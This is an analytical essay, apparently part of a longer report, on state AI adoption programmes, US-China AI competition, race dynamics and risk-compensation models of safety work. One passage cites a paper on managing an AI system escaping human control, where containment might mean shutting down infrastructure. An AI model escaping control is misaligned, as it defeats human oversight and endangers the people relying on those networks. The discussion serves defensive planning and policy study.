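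The plan had no budget of its own. That month the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Civilian agencies paid much less, because developers offered them chatbots for a dollar or less per agency for the first year. The Pentagon opened its own AI portal to staff in December 2025 and counted more than a million users within about two months, though that figure doesn't measure whether their work improved.

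China's cabinet, the State Council, published its "AI Plus" policy in August 2025. The policy, *Opinions of the State Council* (2025), covers science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. It sets targets for the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. It doesn't define penetration, and its list of smart devices includes phones, computers, cars and wearables, so China could get a long way towards 70% just by people replacing their old phones.

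AI Plus has no single budget either. It directs ministries to use public funding and procurement, and to build up "patient capital", meaning investment that can go years without a return. A companion plan for manufacturing aims to select 1,000 model companies and develop two or three with global influence, according to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*.

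Chinese models have become popular. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么* (2026) reports that on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose between models, Chinese models handled 61.2 trillion tokens a week in September 2026, about three times as many as American ones. A year earlier, American models had 76% of the traffic. But OpenRouter's customers come from many countries and can easily switch to a cheaper model, so these figures are a better measure of demand for Chinese models than of adoption in Chinese factories.

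Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by the investor Matt Clifford and published in January 2025, made 50 recommendations. They included a twentyfold increase in publicly controlled computing power by 2030 and "AI growth zones" where data centres get faster planning approval and power connections. The government set aside £2 billion for the plan in June 2025, and in January 2026 it said it had completed 38 of the 50 actions.

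Evidence on whether Microsoft's Copilot benefits British government offices is mixed. In a trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own use of Copilot over roughly the same period and found no good evidence that staff had become more productive.

### Guaranteed demand, power and looser rules

Governments are attractive customers because they are large and rarely go bankrupt, but the American contracts are small compared with the developers' other income. If Anthropic spent $200 million of federal money in one year entirely on extra compute, its compute budget would rise by 0.5%. That is worth about 1.3 days of frontier growth by the formula applied earlier to the hospitals. A chatbot that costs an agency a dollar brings in almost nothing, though the agency may become a paying customer later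 if its staff get used to it.

Most of this demand is also less certain than "guaranteed" implies. American agencies can usually end a contract when it suits them, and Congress funds them one year at a time. A lender would prefer a ten-year commitment, and China's patient capital comes closer to that because it can support a developer before there are enough customers.

Faster approval of power and data centres probably matters more than government contracts. The Action Plan speeds up permits for data centres, chip factories and energy projects, according to Fenwick's *Trump Administration Releases Sweeping AI Action Plan* (2025). The executive order on data centres covers sites that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. It treats training and inference alike, so a company can win approval for a site by promising to serve hospitals, then use the chips there to train its next model. If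 quicker permits gave frontier developers 5% more compute, the frontier would move forward by about 13 days, ten times as far as the $200 million contract would move it. The 5% is invented, but permits affect everything a developer builds, whereas a contract adds only one customer.

It is harder to say how much adoption is to blame for this. A government could speed up data centre permits without buying AI tools for hospitals, or the reverse. The American plan does both, so it is a poor example of selective acceleration. Donald Trump kept pushing for data centres after voters from both parties showed their opposition in the November 2026 midterms, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

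The plan also groups two kinds of rules together by telling agencies to revise or repeal any that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment", as quoted in *White House Launches AI Action Plan and Executive Orders*. A rule about how a hospital must test a diagnostic tool mainly affects deployment, while a rule that makes a developer report safety tests on an unreleased model mainly affects the development of more capable AI. A government that wanted only adoption could relax the first and keep the second. Trump instead cancelled Joe Biden's order on basic safety reporting at the start of his term, months before the adoption plan existed. The adoption drive therefore can't have caused that change, although it may make it harder to reverse.

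### When the state depends on a few developers

A government that runs its hospitals, tax office and army on models from three or four companies may hesitate to restrain those companies. If a regulator ordered a developer to withdraw an unsafe model, public services might stop working. The developer would also know more about the model than the regulator, and officials might rely on the developer for safety advice.

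A government can still act against a company that supplies its AI, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, and Anthropic later sued. The Pentagon could act partly because another supplier was ready, and it used its power to demand fewer limits on the technology. A ministry with only one usable supplier would be in a weaker position, as would a smaller country that buys all its frontier models from abroad.

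### How a hospital programme can look like a threat

International relations scholars call it a "security dilemma" when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel threatened. The second state responds, the first takes the response as proof of danger, and both can end up less safe even though neither wanted a conflict.

In a 1978 article, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when two things are both true: attacking is easier than defending, which makes waiting dangerous, and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI comes close to meeting both conditions. Attackers can exploit a software flaw faster than hospitals can repair it. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether a data centre is being used to read X-rays or plan air strikes.

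Even a purely defensive programme can worry a rival. American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had kept access to parts of American infrastructure for at least five years. If the United States used AI to fix security flaws in its power and water systems, the hackers would lose some of that access, and the Chinese government might pay for better hacking tools to regain it.

Rival states can find plenty to worry about in each other's official AI plans. Most of AI Plus concerns factories, schools, farms and care for the elderly, but the State Council also wants China to get better at using AI in "maintaining and shaping national security". OODA Loop's *China's State Council Issues Strategic Guidance on AI*, written for an American security audience, discusses the policy alongside China's programme for sharing technology between civilian companies and the army. The American plan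 calls for the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to keep comparing their AI adoption with that of rival security establishments and to adjust it in response.

There is less evidence that either adoption programme caused the other. China released AI Plus about five weeks after the American Action Plan, but had announced it in March 2024. The Action Plan came from an order Trump signed in his first week in office, when people in Washington were already talking about racing China.

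A simple model shows when such reactions would matter. Suppose a rival treats an amount *P* of a civilian programme as if it were military spending, and each government then matches a fraction *f* of any increase by the other. All their responses together add up to

*P* × *f* / (1 − *f*).

If the rival counts a tenth of a $4 billion hospital programme as military, *P* is $400 million. If each side matches half of what the other does, the responses total $400 million, a tenth of the programme's cost. If each matches nine tenths, they total $3.6 billion, nearly as much as the programme. Nobody has measured *f* for AI, and some of the extra money would go to drones or hacking teams instead of frontier models. But the model suggests that a government should worry most about alarming a rival when the two already react strongly to each other.

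Military adoption can also bring states close to conflict without any increase in spending. According to a CNN report relayed by Huxiu, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot in spring 2026 to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN had four sources, but the Pentagon declined to comment and China's foreign ministry said it didn't know of the incident. If the account is right, a better model might have prevented the mistake, as might a rule requiring someone to check the evidence before aircraft take off.

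### Ding's case for spreading technology

Governments might have less reason to race if they agreed with Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. His 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* examines why some countries gained economically from past industrial revolutions while others fell behind. Ding thinks that how widely a country spread a general-purpose technology, one useful in most of the economy, mattered more than whether it invented the key technology first and dominated the new industry, which is the usual explanation.

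Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, yet the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes America's rise largely to machine tools, which American companies used to make everything from sewing machines to bicycles. America had trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who could adapt the tools to each industry. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. But the United States spread computers through more of its economy, helped by universities that trained many more software engineers, and Japan never caught up.

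Technologies take this long to spread because buyers have to change how they work. The first factory owners to buy electric motors often replaced the steam engine with one big motor. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor, but that took decades. A hospital that adds a chatbot to an old records system is probably at a similar early stage.

Ding's theory suggests that a country worried about its rivals should train technicians and help ordinary companies use AI, and that a few months' lead at the frontier isn't worth great risks. He has also argued that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it, so Americans shouldn't panic at every Chinese breakthrough.

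The theory rests on only a few industrial revolutions, and the outcome of each has other possible explanations. Japan's financial crash in the early 1990s would have held it back whatever it did with computers. The theory also concerns economic growth over decades, so it may be a poor guide to a sudden military advantage. AI could differ from electricity if it automates the work of adapting itself to each industry. A country with the best model might then spread it faster than a country with more engineers.

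Even if governments fully accepted Ding's view, companies would still compete at the frontier and spend the fees hospitals pay them on research compute. But governments might stop adding to the pressure by subsidising frontier models or resisting safety rules for fear of coming second. They could also start racing to adopt AI, and an army that adopts it in a hurry is more likely to send troops after the wrong ship.

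### Whether budgets and chips fit the theory

In the United States, the Action Plan's diagnosis is close to Ding's, since it treats slow adoption as the main obstacle. But it also promises a "roadmap to victory" in a race for global dominance, according to the copy of its introduction that Chiang posted. AI spending fits Ding's diagnosis even less well. Most of it is private investment by the largest technology companies, and the administration asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research and technical education, by more than half for 2026. Congress rejected most of the cut, but a government that believed national power depended on training more engineers would have been unlikely to request it.

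American chip policy is harder to interpret because limits on chips slow the everyday use of AI as well as the training of new models. The best processor that Chinese buyers can get under licence is Nvidia's H200, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department also restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, which lets Chinese companies rent computing power they can't buy. These limits could be meant to slow China's adoption of AI or to stay ahead at the frontier.

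Officials mostly give the second reason. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI, TechRadar reports. Trump said he wanted China to get only "older chips" and would accept selling it none, but said China would then make its own. His cabinet is divided on this, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours chip sales, according to KJZZ.

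China fits the theory better. All the numerical targets at the start of AI Plus concern adoption rather than the capability of China's best model. The State Council wants AI education at every level of schooling and AI skills for workers in all industries, which is close to what Ding would recommend. Mateusz, a researcher who studied the question at Convergence Analysis in early 2025, concluded that the Chinese Communist Party was mostly interested in specific applications and treated AI as one priority among many.

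Yet AI Plus also calls for breakthroughs in AI chips, new model architectures and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. A state fund set up in 2024 has 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, to invest in semiconductors. Bessent says China has also ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own chip industry. He has an interest in describing American controls as a success, but if he is right, neither theory fully explains China's policy. A government that cared only about quick adoption, or only about catching up at the frontier next year, would buy the H200. China seems willing to have less compute now so that Washington can't cut it off later, as we'd expect of a government in a security dilemma.

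Both countries have pursued adoption while continuing to compete at the frontier. China puts more weight on adoption, but it has less choice because it has fewer advanced chips, so its current policy may not show what it would do if it had more of them.

### Is there really a race?

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that "race" is the wrong metaphor because AI has no finish line, unlike the space race, which ended with the Moon landing. They argue that a country could win permanently only by using a temporary lead to conquer or disable the other side.

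They also think that racing ahead can speed up a rival, because knowledge about AI leaks. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. The release still showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a similar model four months later. Companies can also train a model on the answers of a rival's model, a practice called distillation. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

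Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, used to make the most advanced chips, and stealth aircraft have stayed in few hands for decades. Those leads depend on factories and skills that are hard to copy, while AI methods spread through papers, products and people who change jobs. They therefore think a lead in AI is worth having, but doesn't justify an exemption from normal regulation any more than a lead in medicines or cars would.

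Arbel and Tokson's most worrying claim is that talk of a race can create one. If American officials treat every Chinese programme as a bid for dominance, they'll respond in ways that alarm China, and China's response will then seem to prove them right. Talk of a race also gives developers an excuse to neglect safety. Arbel and Tokson quote Hegseth's view that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" between AI and people.

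Politicians in both American parties disagree with them. Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Democratic senator Chuck Schumer said a country that falls behind on AI will fall behind everywhere.

The more developed argument for racing relies on what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to allow complete world domination. In *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the first country to build sufficiently powerful AI could gain something close to this. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a coalition of democracies should seek a clear lead and then share the benefits with countries that join it. People who hold this view often add that China will race whatever the United States does, so American restraint would only give China the lead.

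Mateusz breaks this argument into separate claims: that AI could provide such an advantage at all, that the United States could get it soon enough, that American dominance would be good, and that racing would still be the best option after China reacted. He doubts that the United States could gain the advantage in time, since even very large advantages didn't let it impose its will on Vietnam, Afghanistan or Iraq. A failed attempt might leave two heavily armed powers in a Cold War-style standoff.

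How much a lead matters depends on how fast AI can improve itself. If progress stays near its recent pace, a rival six months behind is in much the same position as the leader. If six months of self-improvement produced weapons that nobody could counter, being first could matter enormously, even if the rival learned every secret six months later. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent such rapid gains. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled is some evidence against this, but a doubling is far too small to give a decisive advantage.

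Both sides could agree that governments are competing hard, which is enough to count as a capability race as critics of selective acceleration use the term. Arbel and Tokson deny that anyone can win the race permanently. If they are right about leaks, the critics' case is a little stronger, because whatever an adoption programme adds to the American frontier will also reach Chinese developers.

### The accord and the US–China dialogue

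On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

The signatories met officials again on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed that by the end of the year they would set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of their models. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. None of these milestones limits how fast a company may improve its models.

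Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng chaired it, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Later that month the two governments announced, in nearly identical words, a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Huxiu suggests that the near-boarding of the Chinese ship prompted the channel, because CNN published its story two days before the talks, but neither government has connected the two.

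A US-China channel for reporting AI incidents addresses part of the security dilemma. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects it to cover incidents such as an AI-driven cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If an American company's agents did that in China, a quick and credible warning might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on which ones to share. In mid-November it was still unclear what would count as an incident or who would answer on each side, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

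Before the leaders met again, Bessent said that the two sides would keep competing and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The new limits on remote access to chips came six days later, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

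Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It sounds broader than the one Xi reached with Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither government has explained how anyone would verify compliance.

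Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, a clear change from September. When a reporter asked what minimal safeguards would mean, Trump said he and Xi hadn't discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The governments scheduled the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, and the two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Chan thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He also thinks Trump is willing to talk partly because Trump is confident that the United States is ahead. If so, a strong new Chinese model could make Trump less willing.

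## Whether better defences lower the stakes or invite more risk

Governments and companies hurry AI development partly because so much seems to depend on the outcome. If hospitals, banks and power grids could withstand people attacking them with AI, less would depend on it, and governments and companies might feel able to slow down. They might also feel able to go faster, since a mistake would do less harm.

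The stakes in a capability race are the damage if somebody releases a dangerous system and the prize for being first, or equivalently the harm from losing. Better defences nearly always reduce the damage, but only sometimes reduce the prize.

### What defences do to the damage and the prize

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) considers what society can do about harmful uses of AI, given which AI abilities exist and who has them. Society can *avoid* a harmful use by making it harder or more costly to attempt, *defend* against it so that the attempt fails, or *remedy* the harm after an attempt succeeds. The table applies these three responses to an attack on the hospital network.

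| Measure | Example | Effect on the damage | Effect on the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Detect intruders early and help to prosecute them | Fewer attacks | Smaller, if attackers expect punishment |
| Defend | Patch flaws and train staff to spot fake emails | Fewer successful attacks | Smaller, because the ability to attack achieves less |
| Remedy | Keep backup power and rehearse restoring the systems | Less harm per attack | Smaller for someone who wants disruption, unchanged for someone stealing records |

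Military strategists call it deterrence by denial when an attacker holds back because the attack would achieve little, and deterrence by punishment when the attacker fears the consequences. Suppose a foreign government wants a better hacking model so it can shut down hospitals in a crisis. If the hospitals would be running again within an hour, the government has less reason to race for the model.

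However, the ability to attack is only part of the prize for reaching a new level of capability first. A company also gains customers, and a government gains economic growth and better military planning. As an invented example, if the ability to attack accounts for 20 units of a prize worth 100, and defences make attacks half as useful, the prize falls only to 90. The drop would probably be even smaller for a company that sells software tools.

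Defences can also increase the reward for winning the race. Bernardi and colleagues point out that developers and regulators often limit a model's dangerous abilities by restricting useful ones, for example by removing knowledge of virology that students and scientists need. In a well-defended society, a developer could sell an unrestricted model to far more people, so building it first would be more profitable. And a defence that only one country has may increase that country's advantage, as with Nielsen's missile shield.

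### How little anyone has tested

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested", and finds little concrete evidence that most measures work in an AI context. Its examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, plans for responding to cyberattacks, media literacy courses and rules that keep a person involved in decisions. Research on disasters, climate and health suggests that such preparation can reduce vulnerability, but a plan that works for floods may not work against an attacker who adapts to it.

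A society's resilience is also hard to measure. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a set of indicators because so many things affect resilience. A hospital network can count its software patches, but that count doesn't show whether doctors could treat patients for a week without their computers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that people can't easily prepare for kinds of incident they haven't seen. It expects coping with Mythos-level hacking to be useful practice for later models.

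*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) gives a reason to invest in resilience anyway. If an AI system escaped human control, a government might have to restrict or shut down networks and other critical infrastructure to contain it, and the shutdown could itself kill people. Hospitals that can manage without those networks make a shutdown more survivable, and make it more believable that a government would order one. The paper describes such preparation as much more achievable than slowing AI development, which is politically contentious, or solving alignment, which may not be possible in time.

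### A developer who responds to safety

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely cancelled out the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Many later studies found little or no such risk compensation. But some must exist, because people would drive more carefully if a metal spike on the steering wheel pointed at their chest.

Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, uses a simple model to work out when risk compensation should be large. An AI developer chooses a level of capability *C*, which covers both how capable its system is and how widely it deploys it. Other people have already done an amount *S* of safety work. The system either causes a catastrophe, which the developer values at zero, or works safely, which the developer values at *C* + *k*. Here *k* is the value of life without the system. If the chance of survival is exp(−*C*/*S*),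 where exp(*x*) means the number 2.718 raised to the power *x*, the developer's expected value is

exp(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*).

A little more capability has two effects. It makes success more valuable, which adds exp(−*C*/*S*) for each unit of *C*. It also makes success less likely, which takes away exp(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)/*S*. The developer does best when the gain equals the loss, so that (*C* + *k*)/*S* = 1, or

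*C* = *S* − *k*.

If *S* is smaller than *k*, the developer deploys nothing. Otherwise, putting this choice back into the formula for survival gives

exp(−1 + *k*/*S*).

When *k* is positive, meaning that life without the system is better than the catastrophe, more safety work (a higher *S*) lowers the chance of survival. When *k* is zero, the chance stays at 37% however much safety work anyone does.

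The table sets *k* at 1. The last two columns show what happens if something stops the developer from raising *C* above 1.

| Safety work *S* | *C* with no limit | Survival | *C* with a limit of 1 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 72% | 0.5 | 72% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 1 | 78% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 1 | 88% |

Doubling *S* from 2 to 4 lets the developer have twice the capability at the same risk. Without a limit, the developer triples capability instead, and survival falls from 61% to 47%. This is a rational choice for the developer, whose own expected value rises from 1.21 to 1.89. But people who value life without the system more highly than the developer does can lose. For somebody whose *k* is 10, expected value falls from 6.7 to 6.1.

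### Why a limit reverses the result

With a limit of 1, the developer has nothing more to gain from taking risks once *S* reaches 2, so all further safety work raises the chance of survival. *Notes on risk compensation* illustrates both halves of this pattern with aircraft. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly and fewer people would die in crashes, so making planes safer led to more crashes at first. Once flying was common, further improvements made each flight much safer, because there is little to gain from flying recklessly. Racing drivers, by contrast, can win by going slightly faster, so they can use any extra safety to drive faster, and studies of the American racing series NASCAR have found unusually strong risk compensation.

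The limit could be a law, a shortage of chips, or the most capable system anyone knows how to build. So the effect of safety work depends on how much AI developers are holding back for safety's sake. If they are already going as fast as they can, they have no restraint to relax, and safety work makes the world safer. A commenter on the post saw no "meaningful restraint" in 2024 and thought there might never be any. Trammell largely agreed about 2024, but expected developers to start holding back once systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks.

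A delay in the developer's response limits the added risk temporarily. If *S* rises from 2 to 4 and the developer takes two years to respond, survival is 78% for those two years, then drops to 47%. This helps explain why safety measures usually seem to work when researchers study them soon after they are introduced. It also means a year without any visible response from developers is weak evidence that they won't respond.

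The formula gives extreme results because capability can grow without limit and every extra unit of safety work makes high capability safer in the same proportion. Trammell thinks risk compensation usually cancels only part of the benefit, and he doesn't claim to know how large this effect is for AI.

### When safety work means society's defences

In the model, *S* is anything that makes catastrophe less likely at a given level of capability. Repaired software in a hospital network fits this definition fairly well, but defences differ from a developer's own safety research in several ways.

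Defences also protect against people who were never holding back. A criminal with an open-weight model already does as much damage as the model allows. Patching the flaws that the model can find doesn't tempt the criminal to do more, and no developer can recall the model, so the patches have little restraint to weaken. Trammell likewise recommends making it safer to deploy systems that people were going to deploy anyway, without doing the same to an equal degree for the more capable ones that developers are withholding out of fear. On this reasoning, repairing known flaws invites less risk than promising that hospitals can withstand whatever comes next.

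Many defences also make a disaster milder instead of less likely. They reduce *k*, the gap between life without the system and the disaster. Suppose *S* is 2 and backup systems halve that gap from 1 to 0.5. The developer then raises capability from 1 to 1.5, which increases the chance of a disaster from 39% to 53%. Expected damage still falls by a third, from 0.39 to 0.26, because each disaster does half as much damage.

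As before, defences do harm when they make a developer much less cautious. With *S* at 1.25, the same backup systems would raise the chance of disaster from 18% to 45%, because the developer was very cautious before they were added. Expected damage would rise from 0.18 to 0.23, even though each disaster would be half as bad.

Untested defences bring a further danger because developers may overrate them. If a developer thinks *S* is 4 when it is really 2, it chooses a capability of 3, and the true chance of survival is 22% instead of the 61% it would be with a correct estimate. Honest tests of hospital defences would therefore be useful even if they led to no repairs. Underrating the defences is the safer error. The commenter who doubted that developers were holding back also argued that when developers have very different views of the risk, the least worried one will press ahead, so research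 that gives them all a similar picture makes the world safer even where risk compensation is strong.

Beneficial applications could also make developers more cautious. If existing models already detect cancers early and protect hospitals, life without the next model is better, so *k* is higher. Raising *k* from 1 to 2 when *S* is 4 lowers the chosen capability from 3 to 2 and raises survival from 47% to 61%. This only happens if the people deciding on the next model care about those benefits, and those running a company whose investors expect a new product every six months may not.

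### Adding a rival

Competition gives developers another reason to use safety gains to build more capable systems. Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds interactive tools for studying AI competition, describes this as a safety-performance tradeoff. At any time, a developer can choose a very capable system with a high risk of disaster or a less capable one with a lower risk. A safety breakthrough lets the developer reduce risk without losing performance, or improve performance without adding risk. A developer with a rival close behind is tempted to improve performance, and in the group's model this can cancel out the breakthrough's entire safety benefit.

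The model also has a performance boundary, beyond which further performance costs too much to be practical. Developers at the boundary can't trade extra safety for more performance, so safety improvements always reduce the risk. Safety work therefore helps most reliably when developers are careless, because they are already at the boundary. When developers are somewhat careful, a small safety improvement may just encourage them to take more risks, and only a large one guarantees a safer result. A breakthrough that also moves the boundary outwards would lead even careless developers to take some extra risk.

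A safety improvement can raise total risk in the model, but only if it helps equally at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this worst case "highly unlikely to apply in practice". But it thinks competition often makes risk compensation worse for technologies like AI than for seatbelts or bicycle helmets, where people usually offset only part of the benefit by taking more risks.

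In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find a net rise in risk more easily. Two states compete to be first to use a powerful technology. In each period, a state can use the strongest version it knows how to build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and perhaps learn more. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can use the technology without risk. Each state's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster, 0 if it wins, and −*e* if it loses, where *e* stands for enmity.

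In one worked example, *e* is 0.3, one state is ahead, and using a weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster. If using the strongest version carries a 25% risk, both states wait while one is ahead, and use only the weaker version if the other catches up. The overall chance of disaster is then about 4%. If safety research cuts the 25% risk to 15%, both states use their strongest version immediately, and the overall chance of disaster rises to about 16%.

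The jump is so large partly because the states can choose from only a few levels of capability, whereas real governments can adjust more gradually. The draft also assumes that each state knows exactly how much the other knows, which is far from true of the United States and China.

Still, the model is useful because it includes both the damage from a disaster and the cost of losing the race. Suppose a disaster would cost each state 100 units and losing would cost 30, which makes *e* 0.3. If better defences halve the damage from a disaster to 50 but leave the cost of losing unchanged, losing becomes 60% as bad as a disaster, so *e* rises to 0.6. With the 25% risk from the example, both states then stop waiting and use their strongest version, and the race ends in disaster about 27% of the time. Expected damage to each state rises from roughly 4 units to 13.

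If the defences also halve the harm from losing the race, *e* stays at 0.3. Both states keep waiting, the chance of disaster stays at 4%, and expected damage falls to 2 units. In this example, defences make everyone safer if they reduce the harm from losing as well as the damage from a disaster, but backfire if they reduce only the damage. For hospitals, that favours defences that would weaken a rival's attack over those that help only after an accident, though someone still has to prepare for accidents.

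This is one example with chosen numbers, but Stafford and colleagues find across many settings that lower enmity never increases the risk. They also find that a state that is behind can be more dangerous than one that has caught up, if it hates losing and has a reasonable chance of winning by rushing out an inferior version. A state too far behind to win has no reason to take that risk.

### Cheaper compute and the safety tax

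The race models above take each competitor's resources as given, but adoption programmes can change them. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Performance grows with the compute allocated to it, raised to a power β. Safety grows with its own compute, raised to a power α, but becomes harder to achieve as performance rises, at a rate set by θ. This added difficulty is a "safety tax".

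Suppose every developer doubles its compute and divides it as before. Safety is then multiplied by

2^(α − θβ).

If α and β are both 0.5, safety grows with the square root of compute before the safety tax is applied. With a light tax of θ = 0.5, doubling compute makes safety about 19% higher on the model's scale. With a heavy tax of θ = 1.5, it makes safety about 16% lower. So cheap compute for everyone, which a government might provide by subsidising data centres for hospital AI, improves safety if safe systems are easy to build but reduces it if they quickly become harder to build as capability grows. Nobody knows the value of θ for frontier models.

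A buyer could also favour one developer. Jensen and colleagues find that a big enough subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster as unlikely as desired, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. A smaller subsidy usually makes the race safer if it goes to a developer who takes safety much more seriously than its rivals, but often makes the race more dangerous if it goes to one who is only somewhat more careful. A hospital programme that buys from the slightly more careful of two leading companies might therefore do harm. The result assumes that the winner's prize is fixed, so it may not hold for companies that earn more with every improvement.

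### An experiment on falling behind

Formal models assume competitors calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how 338 people recruited online behaved when paired as rival technology companies. In each round, each participant chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so a race lasted nine rounds on average.

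Choosing Unsafe also earned more points in each round. Two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. When their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end received 100 points, or each player received 50 if they tied. But a player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

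Under these rules, a player's better choice can depend on what the rival does. In a nine-round race with a 60% maximum, a player facing a rival who always plays Safe expects 59 points from always playing Safe and about 49 from always playing Unsafe. Against a rival who always plays Unsafe, the player expects about 5 points from always playing Safe and about 27 from always playing Unsafe. A sensible player who would rather be careful may therefore still copy a reckless rival.

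Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Participants chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and people who liked gambling in a separate test weren't more likely to choose it. The first result is mild evidence against risk compensation, since lowering the maximum risk by a third didn't detectably increase risk-taking. The researchers later added a group with a 10% maximum. This group seemed to take more risks, but the difference wasn't statistically clear once the researchers looked at later rounds and accounted for players' earlier choices.

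If the players were level and a participant had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 80% to 90% higher when the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This was the most consistent of the other patterns examined. The effect of position in the race was less clear. After both players had chosen Safe, each step a participant was ahead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe, but this was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For a participant who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates suggest that being further ahead slightly raised the odds of choosing Unsafe again.

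The paper's title therefore claims more than the data can support. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these later findings are exploratory and don't establish causes. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas a dangerous AI system could hurt everybody. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that recklessness spreads from one competitor to another, and better hospital security would not prevent that.

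### What is known about real developers

Nobody has measured how much more risk AI developers take when someone else makes AI safer. The usual example is RLHF, the training method behind ChatGPT. It made models more reliable, and Trammell suggests that it may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. That is plausible, but it is hard to tell whether companies released those models because they seemed safe enough or because they had become good enough to sell.

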